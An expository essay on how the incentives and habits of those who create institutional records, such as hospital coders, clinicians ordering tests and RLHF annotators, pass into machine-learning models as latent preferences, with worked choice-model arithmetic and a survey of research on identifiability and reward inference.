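# How the way records were produced shapes what a learned model values

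## Institutional records and what it means for a model to value something

Institutional records are data that an organisation produces in its ordinary work, such as billing codes, chat logs and records of posts that moderators removed. Hospitals, online platforms and AI companies keep huge numbers of these records and reuse them as training data, the examples from which a machine-learning model learns patterns. The people who made the records had aims other than training a model. A clinician wanted to treat the patient and finish the afternoon's appointments. An annotator, someone paid to label data or compare a model's answers, wanted to finish the batch. Some of those aims and habits may carry over into the model, and some of those that do may deserve to be called preferences.

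### One diagnosis code, from bedside to training set

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the most widely used catalogue of diseases, gives each condition, such as a stroke, a code. Since 1983, Medicare has based its payments to American hospitals on these codes. In *Measuring Diagnoses*, O'Malley, Cook and colleagues (2005) traced how a hospital stay becomes a code.

A stroke interrupts the blood supply to part of the brain, but somebody has to notice it before it can be recorded. A patient may report the headache and leave out the dizziness. For the brief attacks that can warn of a stroke, no blood test or scan could settle the diagnosis at the time, and clinicians in the studies that O'Malley and colleagues cite agreed with one another only 57% of the time. Staff write up the hospital stay, and at discharge the physician lists the diagnoses in words. A coder then reads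 the file and assigns a category. Under the ICD version then in use, the coder would choose code 431 if the doctor wrote "intracerebral hemorrhage" and 436 if the doctor wrote "cerebrovascular accident", although both could be technically correct for the same patient. Software then sorts the codes into payment groups for billing.

A recorder is a person or software system whose decisions create the record. Here, the clinician and the coder are both recorders. The recording process is everything that determines whether a record is made, who makes it, which categories it uses and what incentives apply. It starts before anyone writes anything down. *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data Use* (Verheij, Curcin and colleagues, 2018) compares British and Dutch blood pressure readings. The British payment scheme for family doctors encouraged readings across the whole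 population, while the Dutch one rewarded them only for patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes. An empty field in a Dutch file therefore reflects the payment rule as much as the patient's good health. This is an example of selective recording, in which a record exists only where someone chose to look, test, report or act. Laboratory tests are the best-studied case.

Doctors also don't record everything they notice. Family doctors may hesitate to enter heavy drinking or an uncertain diagnosis of depression if other professionals, or the patient, will read the entry. The available categories also limit what they can record. One classification for family medicine has only about 600 codes for diagnoses and symptoms together. Payment can affect which label a doctor chooses, and some British doctors recorded depression as "low mood" in response to how they were paid. Verheij and colleagues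 list thirteen such possible sources of bias, drawn from experience and earlier literature, and acknowledge that nobody knew how large most of the effects were.

Audits catch some of this, but only the kinds of error their designers looked for. Gabel, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software*, ran automatic rules over the 2019 admissions of the hospitals of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In about a third of admissions, the laboratory results, nursing notes or other clinical data indicated a disease for which the coders had entered no code. The rules are blunt (a single arterial pH below 7.35 counts as acidemia), so some of the gaps may be cases where a doctor saw the result and thought it unimportant. The rules flagged missing codes, some of which would have justified a higher payment, but did not look for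 codes for diseases the patient did not have. A hospital that adopted such an audit would end up with more codes, and probably more accurate ones, but the audit would leave any unsupported codes in place.

The records are then stored and extracted. The electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of a patient's tests, notes, codes and treatments, is stored in databases built for clinical work, and engineers copy parts of it into tables for researchers. Different extraction tools can give different results, and vendors often keep secret how their tools work. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap between the patient's condition and the model's data that can widen at every stage. Part of this gap arises at the bedside, because nurses and doctors may learn things in conversation that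 are never entered into the system.

The resulting codes vary widely in quality. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, a review from June 2026, cites studies in which hospital codes captured between 36% and 94% of true heart attacks. *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* covers four Tasmanian emergency departments where clinicians choose the codes themselves. It reports that 66.8% of codes were accurate and 4.3% were plainly incorrect, with more than a quarter in between. The reviewers agreed with each other on accuracy in 69.3% of cases, so these figures are themselves uncertain.

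### Three ways of learning from records

The oldest way is to predict a label, the recorded answer that a model learns to reproduce. Albu and colleagues worked on such a model in Leuven, Belgium, to predict bloodstream infections that start from a catheter. For each past admission, the model receives what the file held up to a given moment and returns a probability of infection. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until those probabilities fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The hospital's software can then request a new prediction at set intervals, such as every 24 hours, and alert staff. The label is often a proxy label, which stands in for what people want to know. For example, an infection appears in the data as no infection if nobody took a blood culture.

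A second way to train a model needs no separate label. The model reads a sequence and learns to predict the next item, called a token. Language models start this way, with words and pieces of words as tokens, and learn to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only gone through this stage. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders.

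Researchers now treat health records the same way. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) describes a workflow that turns a patient into a string of tokens, with demographic details first and then vital signs, tests, drugs and procedures in order of time. Researchers can estimate the chance of an event by having the model generate many possible continuations of a patient's file and counting how often the event appears before, for example, discharge. Strictly, the model forecasts the next entry in the file. Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale* that a diagnosis already in a file tends to come up again at later visits, so a model can earn a high score by predicting the repeats while doing much worse on new illness.

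After coders choose categories for a hospital's records, engineers choose again when they build the vocabulary and decide what counts as a token, and this second choice also changes what the model can learn. *Representation Before Training* (2026) compares a hospital's own event stream with the same data in a format designed by clinical experts. The expert format needed 28.6% as many tokens and cut the vocabulary by 97.8%. With it, predictions improved significantly in four of eight families of tasks and got worse in two.

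The third way is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn text-continuing models into chatbots. Lambert breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect human judgements about answers, typically which of two is better, and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Finally, they have the language model produce answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to raise its scores. RLHF is now one stage among several, alongside imitation of good answers and training on problems whose solutions a computer can check. It is the stage where paid judgements, made in seconds or minutes under somebody's guidelines, most influence the model's direction. Lambert describes reward models as proxies for the true objective.

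### When a pattern counts as a preference

A latent preference is a stable tendency of a model to favour some outcomes over others that nobody specified and that shows in its scores or choices. For example, a company might train its chatbot to refuse requests for weapon designs and find that it also turns away novelists, because hurried annotators marked down anything with a gun in it. The company's policy covers only weapon designs, so the tendency to turn away novelists is a latent preference.

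A model can reproduce a pattern in institutional records without valuing it. Suppose a hospital scans fewer of the patients who arrive at night because fewer technicians are on duty. A model that predicts scans will correctly give night arrivals lower scores, but that forecast doesn't favour scanning them less. If the hospital then uses the scores to decide whom to scan first, night arrivals wait longer, and the staffing pattern becomes a ranking of patients that nobody asked for. The model is the same in both cases, so a predictor's preference lies in its scores together with their use.

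Evidence for such a preference has to come from outside the record. Night arrivals may get lower scores on average because they are less ill. The comparison should therefore be between patients with equal need, measured by something the recording process did not affect, such as a scan that everyone received. The gap should also appear in new patients. Agreement between the score and the hospital's past decisions is not evidence either way, since the model learned from those decisions.

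A reward model ranks answers directly, with no separate step that turns a forecast into a ranking. Its latent preferences can be tested with pairs of answers that have the same content but differ in one respect, such as length or a flattering first line. If the model ranks the longer answer higher across many different questions, and the guidelines asked for accuracy, it has a latent preference for length. People often like long answers because they contain more information, so a careless comparison will mistake a preference for information for a preference for length. Whether the language model takes on the reward model's preference in later training is a separate question.

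Language models are the hardest of the three, because they can express almost any preference on request. A model may write in favour of faster discharge when continuing an administrator's memo, and ask for another night in the ward when continuing a patient's diary. Neither text is much evidence of what the model values. A choice is better evidence if it stays the same when the tester rewords the question, swaps the order of the options and removes any role for the model to play. It is stronger evidence still if the model gives up part of its assigned task to get the favoured outcome. A tester can also ask a model what the moderators of a platform would do with a post, and then ask what ought to happen to it. If the moderators' habit appears only in the first answer, the model has learned what the moderators do. If the habit also appears in the second, and in cases unlike any the moderators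 handled, the model has begun to apply it as its own standard.

The second answer may also be imitation, of people who write about what ought to happen, and no test of behaviour rules that out. For most practical purposes this makes little difference. A tendency functions as a preference if it decides outcomes, holds across settings and persists when the model has to give something up for it, whatever produces the tendency and whether or not the model feels anything. The case against attributing preferences to the predictor is stronger. Nothing in a skewed triage score resembles an aim, and calling it a preference is shorthand for the score's effects on people. "Valuing" in the fuller sense applies only to a system that can carry the same tendency from one kind of task to another.

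### Good reasons for bad records

Researchers worried about reusing records long before these models existed. In the 1950s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, working with Egon Bittner, tried to find out how the psychiatric outpatient clinic at UCLA chose which applicants to treat. Garfinkel's 1967 chapter on the study, which also appeared in German as *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (2000), reports what they could learn from 661 cases. They could read a patient's sex directly from the file in 99.5% of cases and age in 91.2%, but occupation in only 39% and education in 35.3%. The files were least complete on some of what a study of selection needed. For example, only 9.6% showed directly whether the staff had planned or improvised the intake conference.

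Garfinkel traced the gaps to people doing their jobs properly, and thought carelessness the least interesting explanation. He called the gaps "normal, natural troubles", a phrase that Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022) quote in *Holding AI to Account*. Staff can record a patient's age at a glance, but a job history takes an interview. Candour can damage a career. A clinician who takes a form seriously may distort a case by ticking "yes" or "no" where neither fits. Above all, staff kept the folder in case the clinic later had to show that it had dealt with the patient properly. Colleagues who knew the patient, the writer and the clinic's routines could read it easily, but someone who wanted statistics found a mess. A model that learns from the folder alone is in the same position as that outsider. A Dutch doctor describes a similar motive for keeping records in *Enhancing Standardized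 and Structured Recording by Elderly Care Physicians*, a 2024 interview study: "You do write down a lot just in case."

In the editorial *Use and Abuse of Computer-Stored Medical Records* (1991), Johan van der Lei of Erasmus University in Rotterdam proposed a first law of medical informatics: data shall be used only for the purpose for which they were collected. *Three controversies in health data science* (Peek and Rodrigues, 2018) reports that his reason was that people easily misread health data outside the setting that produced them. The paper also cites a study in which some doctors updated the list of a patient's problems in 5% of visits and others in 60%, so the list means little to a reader who does not know the doctor.

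Taken literally, the law would forbid nearly all training on institutional records, and it would have kept medicine from learning a good deal. Peek and Rodrigues point to an Australian study that linked the records of 10.9 million people and found 24% more cancer among those who had had CT scans, which no trial was likely to have shown. Verheij and colleagues prefer an older standard from the quality engineer Joseph Juran, that data are good if they are fit for their intended use. That seems the better rule, though someone must then check fitness for each new use.

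### The claim that scale washes habits out

With enough hospitals, moderators or annotators, individual quirks cancel out and the common signal remains, but so does any bias the recorders share. Many people who build models would skip the check because they rely on the quirks cancelling out. A thousand coders who misread handwriting will make different mistakes, so a model that learns from all of them may do better than any one of them. But if they all work under the same payment rule, their records are biased in the same direction, and collecting more records only measures that bias more precisely. As Peek and Rodrigues put it in statistical terms, larger numbers reduce variance but don't change bias.

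Pooling records from varied institutions is a stronger remedy for skew than collecting more records, since institutions may be skewed in different ways, but it isn't guaranteed to work. Verheij and colleagues warn that an average over British and Dutch blood pressure readings would be invalid, because the two sets cover different kinds of patient. A defender of scale could reply that a model that sees the country on each file might learn each country's practices and allow for them. This may be true, and could be tested by training one model on a single institution's records and another on many, then checking both against a measure of need that none of the institutions produced. If the defender is right, the skew should shrink as institutions with different rules join the data, and stay the same if the added institutions share the old rules.

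## How a recorder's incentives enter a learned model

A payment rule can affect a model trained without any payment data, because the rule affects the choices recorders make, such as which of two defensible codes a coder enters or which of two answers an annotator marks as better. Economists and psychologists describe such choices with a simple formula, which also shows how the incentive enters a model trained on the resulting records.

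### A coder with a borderline file

Suppose a coder has to classify a hospital stay as "simple" or "complex". The file leans towards simple, but the hospital earns more for complex. The logistic choice rule combines the two influences into a probability:

P(complex) = sigmoid(evidence + payment weight × payment difference)

P(complex) is the probability that the coder enters the complex code. *Evidence* is how strongly the file supports that code. It is positive if the file favours the complex code, negative if it favours the simple one, and zero if it favours neither. The *payment difference* is the extra money the hospital gets for the complex code, in thousands of dollars, and the *payment weight* is how strongly each extra thousand dollars influences the coder. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1, where exp(−z) is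 about 2.718 raised to the power −z. A total of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and each additional point multiplies the odds of the complex code by about 2.7.

If the evidence is −1, the payment weight is 1 and the payment difference is 2, the total is −1 + 1 × 2 = 1 and the probability is 0.73. If both codes paid the same, the total would be −1 and the probability 0.27. An honest coder can produce this difference just by searching the file a second time for complications when a complication would pay more.

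The hospital then trains a model on 1,000 files like this one, about 730 of which the coder marked as complex. For each file, the model returns a probability q that the coder chose complex. Training penalises it by −log(q) if the coder did choose complex and by −log(1 − q) if the coder chose simple. The average penalty is smallest when q equals the share of complex codes, so the model learns to return 0.73. That number reflects the effect of the payment, although the training data contain no prices.

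The score of 0.73 correctly forecasts what the coder will enter, and the billing department could use it to predict revenue. It becomes misleading when the hospital treats it as a measure of illness. Suppose the hospital offers a few places on a home-nursing programme to the patients with the highest scores. A second patient has an evenly balanced file and a condition for which both codes pay the same, so the evidence is 0 and the score is 0.50. The first patient ranks higher, with 0.73, despite weaker evidence of a complex illness. The programme therefore favours patients whose diagnoses pay well, although nobody at the hospital decided that it should, and the model has a latent preference.

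How much harm this does depends on how payments vary between patients. If the complex code earned an extra 2 for everyone, all totals would rise equally and the queue would stay in the right order. But a fixed cut-off would let in too many patients. A hospital that enrolled everyone with a score above 0.5 would take patients with evidence as low as −2, instead of stopping at 0 as intended.

### The same arithmetic for chatbots

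Annotators who compare two answers make a similar choice, and developers usually describe it with the Bradley–Terry rule, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

Here a and b are two answers to the same prompt, and the left-hand side is the probability that the annotator picks a. The rewards r(a) and r(b) measure how good each answer is by the annotator's standards. The probability is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, 0.73 when r(a) is higher by 1, and 0.88 when it is higher by 2. Nobody observes the rewards, only the picks, so developers train the reward model to find the values of r that make those picks most probable.

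Suppose hurried annotators give credit for length. If answer a is worse than b by 1 point of quality but gains 2 points for being longer, they will pick a 73% of the time, just as the coder picked the complex code. The reward model then learns to score a above b.

A statistical survey of RLHF by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) includes a real comparison in which several such influences are mixed together. Someone asked two language models who the president of South Africa was. One replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was more accurate, longer and more cautious. One comparison can't show which of these qualities led to the choice. In the simplest kind of reward model, training amounts to a regression on the differences between the two answers, so the model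 learns to reward a quality if preferred answers tend to have more of it than rejected ones. If the accurate answers in a dataset were always the longer ones too, more comparisons of the same kind would not separate accuracy from length.

The rule uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. If a bad mood makes an annotator think less of every answer by the same amount, their comparisons will therefore stay the same, though their ratings on a five-star scale would drop.

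The final stage of training can make a habit stronger than it was in the annotators. Developers adjust the language model to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If r is an answer's reward and τ is the strength of the penalty, the exact solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and differ only in a habit that adds 2 points of reward. Annotators would pick the favoured answer 88% of the time. With τ = 0.5, the language model would produce it about 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, but a weak penalty still pushes towards a stronger habit.

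All of this assumes that annotators have a reward to express. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often do not. This problem belongs with the evidence on paid comparisons.

### One share of codes, several explanations

An analyst who receives the coder's 1,000 files can estimate the share of complex codes precisely, but that share determines only the total inside the sigmoid, which is 1. This total could come from evidence of −1 plus a payment effect of 2, or from evidence of 1 with no payment effect.

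This is a problem of identification, which concerns whether any amount of data could distinguish two explanations. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a precise definition for comparisons, in which a model of how people choose is identifiable if an infinite and exhaustive set of their choices would be enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. By a similar standard, the coder's rule is not identifiable as long as the payment never changes.

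A change in payment can distinguish between explanations that fit the old records equally well. Suppose the payer cuts the difference from 2 to 0.5. The table shows the share of complex codes that each of three such explanations predicts after the cut.

| Explanation | Evidence | Payment weight | Share before the cut | Share after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder illness, coder drawn to the better-paid code | −1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
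| More severe illness, coder indifferent to payment | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Very severe illness, coder wary of the better-paid code | 3 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

If the share falls to 0.38, the total has dropped from 1 to −0.5. Cutting the payment difference by 1.5 lowered the total by 1.5, so the payment weight is 1 and the evidence must have been −1.

This calculation needs several assumptions. Patients must be as ill after the cut as before it, or the analyst needs a comparison group, such as patients with conditions whose payments stayed the same and whose severity would otherwise have followed the same trend. The cut must change the codes without changing the care, because a hospital that stops looking for complications produces different files as well as different codes. The weight the coder gives to payment must also stay the same, which is doubtful if the payer sends in auditors on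 the day of the reform. Finally, nobody here has observed what coders do when there is no payment difference, so the analyst has to trust that the formula still holds in that case.

*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) studied a 1988 reform that changed prices for 43% of Medicare admissions. It found that hospitals mostly moved patients into the codes whose prices had risen most, with little sign that they admitted more patients or treated them more intensively.

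An engineer can use such a reform to correct the model. If the payment difference is one of the model's inputs, training on files from both periods lets the model learn the payment effect, and the engineer can then set the difference to zero when scoring new patients. The score for the borderline file becomes 0.27. Without that input, the model blends the two periods and gives the file a score of about 0.55 if half the training files come from each. Records from many institutions can therefore correct one another, provided that the institutions work under different rules and the model's inputs include the rule behind each record. Laboratory tests that clinicians chose not to order pose a similar identification problem.

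### What the recorder could have chosen

The two formulas above give the recorder two options. Psychologists and economists have long used a version that allows any number. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, used that version to interpret many kinds of human feedback, including behaviour that does not look like a choice. Researchers still use their framework, for instance in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026). The rule is:

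P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / [sum of exp(β × r(ψ(c′))) over every option c′ in C]

C is the set of options the person had, and c is one of them. The grounding function ψ maps each option to the outcome it leads to. Pressing a robot's off switch, for example, has no value in itself, so ψ maps it to the outcome in which the robot stands still from then on. The reward r is the value of that outcome to the person. The parameter β ≥ 0 measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities of all the options add up to 1. When there are two options, β = 1 and the outcomes are the two answers themselves, this is the Bradley–Terry rule.

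Under this rule, a choice is informative only when compared with the other options in C. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so whatever it was about to do was probably worse than standing still. A carpet nobody has walked on is evidence that people want to keep it clean, but only if they could have walked on it. Jeon and colleagues point out that the type of feedback is also a choice, since a person who switches the robot off has also decided not to correct it. They warn that a learner usually has to guess what the options were, and may guess wrong.

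In institutional records, the form often determines which options the recorder has. An annotator who must choose between two poor answers will pick the better one, and the record will look the same as a choice between two excellent answers. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) describes a reward model trained on choices that include an option to reject every answer. Rejection has a reward of zero, so a positive score means that an answer is acceptable for that prompt, and a negative score means that the annotator would rather have no answer. Without that option, the choices rank the answers but don't show whether any of them is acceptable.

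Missing options can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a hospital has no technician to run the scanner at night, and that for a certain kind of patient the clinicians value a scan at 2, observation at 0 and discharge at −2, with β = 1. By day they scan 87% of these patients and observe 12%. At night they observe 88% and discharge the rest. If half the patients arrive at night, the combined records show 50% observed and 43% scanned. A learner that assumes all three options were always available will conclude that the clinicians slightly prefer observation, although they choose the scan about seven times as often as observation when they can do either.

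In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied the mistakes a learner makes when it is wrong about which options a person considered. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its bright packaging catches her eye, and never notices a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A learner that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

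The researchers then ran simulations on small grids, in which a simulated person demonstrated a route past patches of lava and a learner inferred how much the person minded lava and long routes. They varied which routes the person could choose from and which routes the learner believed were available. They measured how much reward the learner lost from each mistake about the available routes, compared with a learner who knew the true options. The median loss was zero for all five kinds of mistake they tested. When both sets of routes included the best route and one set contained the other, the learner lost an average of 0.04 if its set was too small and gained an average of 0.04 if its set was too large.

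One kind was much worse, with a mean cost of 2.059 and a maximum of almost 25. In this kind, the person could not choose the best route, the learner assumed they could, and the person had routes that were missing from the learner's list. The chosen route could then be the worst one on that list. A person who picked the better of two poor routes would appear to be seeking out lava, so the learner would infer the opposite of what they wanted.

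Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes that worst case less likely. This does little to prevent the mistake in the peanut example, where the learner already assumed too many options. It also does little in another simulation, where the person considered only routes that ended at the goal but the learner considered others as well, resulting in a loss of 0.666. Learning from institutional records probably leads to this mistake more often than to the worst case, because an outsider can easily assume a busy recorder had options that the shift, the budget or the form had removed. A hospital could avoid some of these mistakes by recording when the scanner was available.

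### Why behaviour alone does not settle what someone wanted

Even an observer who knows all of a person's options cannot infer the person's values from behaviour alone. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour, with all the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward function fits the observed behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward and repeats what the person did. This holds even if the observer knows how the person would act in every possible situation, so more data cannot help.

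Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and find that it doesn't help here. Among the simplest explanations are a person who wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit, a person who wants exactly what they do at every moment, and a person who wants the reverse and gets every decision wrong. Reversing both the reward and the planner of the sensible explanation also gives another explanation of about the same length. These results hold for any reasonable programming language, though nobody has fully defined "reasonable". The further claim that the sensible explanation is more complicated than these three rests on informal argument.

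The coder's table contains a mild version of the problem. A coder who avoids well-paid codes fits the old records as well as one who seeks them out. An analyst can use a change in payment to tell them apart only if the analyst already believes that illness rates do not jump on the day a price changes and that coders respond to money consistently. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions when they concern what people want and how rationally people pursue it. They think people share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's motives, and they hope that a few will be enough.

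Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a system built to imitate someone can work well with the wrong account of their motives, but a system meant to discover what the person wants cannot. The billing department needs the first kind of system, and the home-nursing programme needs the second.

An early attempt to supply the missing assumptions, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), built particular biases and false beliefs into the learner's model of people, because someone who keeps missing an option due to a bias can seem to dislike it. The program inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together, and when several explanations fitted, it reproduced the range that human volunteers gave.

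In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases instead of listing them in advance. They simulated people who moved around grids collecting rewards, some of them short-sighted, some over- or underconfident, and some easily tempted by a small reward nearby. A neural network had to learn both how these people planned and what they wanted. The researchers assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions: that the person was close to optimal, or that the learner knew the true rewards in some of the tasks. Averaged over all the simulated people, acting on the inferred rewards earned 85% to 90% of the maximum, compared with about 80% when everyone was treated as noisily rational, as in the choice rule above.

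When Shah and colleagues removed the near-optimal starting point, the best version earned 2.6% of the reward. That version was also the best at predicting what the person would do on new grids. For an optimal person, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the corresponding version that recovered most of the reward. So predicting recorders' behaviour well is no evidence that a model has separated what they wanted from how they worked. The experiments involved no real people, and the network also limited the results, since the researchers recovered 98% of the reward when they used an exact model of an optimal person instead.

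A hospital could assume that its coders are close to optimal, because they mostly enter what the file supports. Or it could use a sample of patients whose condition somebody has established independently as the tasks with known rewards.

The assumptions don't have to be exactly right, though a badly wrong one does a lot of damage. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the wrong kind of decision-maker did far more damage than the irrationality itself. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how errors in the assumed behaviour affect the inferred reward. It proves that a tiny error in the assumed behaviour can lead to a huge error in the reward, but the proof uses an artificial person whose behaviour departs from the assumption at exactly the actions in the dataset. The paper also considers people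 whose choices respond smoothly to reward. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. For such people, it proves that the expected squared error in the reward is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the assumed behaviour.

In the coder example, the error in the estimated evidence shrinks in proportion to the error in the assumed payment weight. An analyst who ignores payment overestimates the evidence by 2 points, and one who sets the payment weight at 0.9 instead of 1 overestimates it by 0.2. Hong and colleagues assume that the correct account of the person would identify the reward, so their result doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. But it does mean that a rough payment weight is useful to an analyst who has an independent reason to believe it.

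Institutions can also change the recorder to suit the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had volunteers compare stretches of a simulated vehicle's route under a fixed scoring system. Training them to use a particular rule brought their choices close to it. For one of the rules, the training had no effect when they had to apply it in a new setting, perhaps because the task was tiring.

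### When the recording process leaves no trace

An influence on recorders can affect the model only if it changes what they record. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which proposes a way to audit annotators' working conditions, treats those conditions as a problem only when they change the recorded labels. Fatigue, for example, does no harm if a tired annotator picks the same answers as a rested one.

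Some influences change entries but cancel out when the entries are compared. Anything that raises two answers' scores equally leaves the difference between them unchanged. A payment difference that is the same for every patient doesn't change their order, but it does move them all relative to a fixed cut-off.

Random influences on coders can bias a model even when they average to zero. Suppose payment pushes half the coders up by 2 points, nervousness about audits pushes the other half down by 2, and chance decides who codes which file. For a file with evidence of −1, the first group enters the complex code with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.05, so the model learns 0.39 instead of the 0.27 it would learn without any push. The model still ranks patients by the strength of their evidence, because stronger evidence makes both groups more likely to enter the complex code.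 That ranking may not hold if the nervous coders work mainly at hospitals for poorer patients, because the model can then use anything in the file that reveals the hospital to lower those patients' scores.

A hospital can also replace the labels. It might pay outside coders the same fee for either code and train the model on their choices, which should bring the payment weight close to zero. But those coders would still be reading files that other people wrote. If the ward staff looked harder for complications when complications paid, the payment has already affected the files, and even an impartial coder's labels will reflect that.

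## What models learn from the tests clinicians chose to order

Ward staff influence a patient's file long before a coder opens it by deciding which tests to run. They often order a test because something worries them, but the file records only the test.

### From a worry to a number in the file

Nurses often recognise that a patient is getting worse by intuition rather than from routine measurements, according to *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015). Suppose a nurse notices that a patient looks grey and answers slowly, and calls a doctor, who orders a lactate test. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, and doctors often measure it when they suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The laboratory's computer stores a result of 4.2 with the time. A model trained on this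 record can learn from both the result and the fact that the doctor ordered the test.

In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Overmars, Niemantsverdriet and colleagues (2022) use examples from their hospital laboratory in Utrecht to describe how little of the doctor's reasoning is recorded. A request for an X-ray includes the doctor's question, such as "pneumonia?", but a request for a blood test usually doesn't. A test can therefore be missing because the doctor expected a normal result or because the diagnosis was already clear. If a patient has no fever, the doctor may skip the test for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, which would probably have been normal. The doctor may also skip the antibody test when a patient has the obvious rash of shingles, though that result would probably have been abnormal. Sometimes no clinician decides whether a test is run, as when a laboratory automatically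 runs a second thyroid test only if the first is out of range.

### When the order predicts better than the result

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well laboratory test orders predict survival when the test results are left out. They examined 272 common tests in the records of 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005. The outcome was whether the records showed the patient as alive three years after that year ended.

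In one experiment, the model used only a patient's age, sex and race and whether a particular test had been ordered. An order was associated with significantly different odds of survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of these, patients with an order had higher odds of dying, and the odds for blood gas tests were among the highest. The odds of dying were lower for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen. Doctors at these hospitals typically order those two tests at routine check-ups.

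The time when a test is ordered can predict survival better than the result does. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count taken at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Among those tested at 4 pm, 93.0% survived if the count was abnormally low and 91.4% if it was abnormally high. The interval since the previous test was even more predictive. Of patients who had a normal count less than a day after their last one, 78.9% survived, compared with more than 95% of those who had an abnormal count at least a year after their last one. Doctors seldom repeat a blood count within hours unless they think the patient is ill.

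For the 210 tests where this was possible, Agniel and colleagues then compared a model given the test result with one given only the timing (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient last had the same test). For 36 tests, neither the result nor the timing improved on predictions from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the remaining 174.

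That figure depends heavily on repeated tests. When the models used a single test per patient, the result was the best single predictor for 106 tests and the hour was the best for 104. Some orders at 4 am are also routine rather than a sign of a doctor's alarm. Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024), in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, note that hospitals typically take blood in the early morning, and inpatients are sicker than people who only visit. Separating inpatients from everyone else explained some, but not all, of the effect of the hour in Boston. Agniel and colleagues also deliberately kept their models simple, leaving out diagnoses and medicines. A model that included those might rely less on timing, so the study shows that timing carries information but not how much a modern model uses it.

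The number of tests depends on illness too. To measure illness independently of how full the record was, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, used the class that an anaesthetist gives each patient before an operation, based partly on an examination. In a sample of 10,000 patients, they counted the days in the previous year on which each patient had laboratory results. Patients in class 4, whose disease is a constant threat to life, had 5.05 times as many such days as healthy patients in class 1, after adjustment for age, diagnosis, procedure and other factors. They also had 6.85 times as many days with medication orders.

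Developers often drop patients with too little data, so the patients in the training set are sicker on average than the hospital's patients as a whole. One study that Rusanov and colleagues cite had enough data for only 59.7% of 122,270 eligible patients. Patients can also have a lot of data for reasons other than disease. Those with a pregnancy-related diagnosis averaged 6.3 days with laboratory results, compared with 5.7 for patients with severe systemic disease, presumably because antenatal care includes regular tests.

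### Why nobody can split the value from the order

When doctors' decisions to test can depend on the lactate level itself, an engineer can't use records alone to separate what the lactate value reveals about the patient from what the order reveals about the doctor, in order to keep the first and discard the second. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*.

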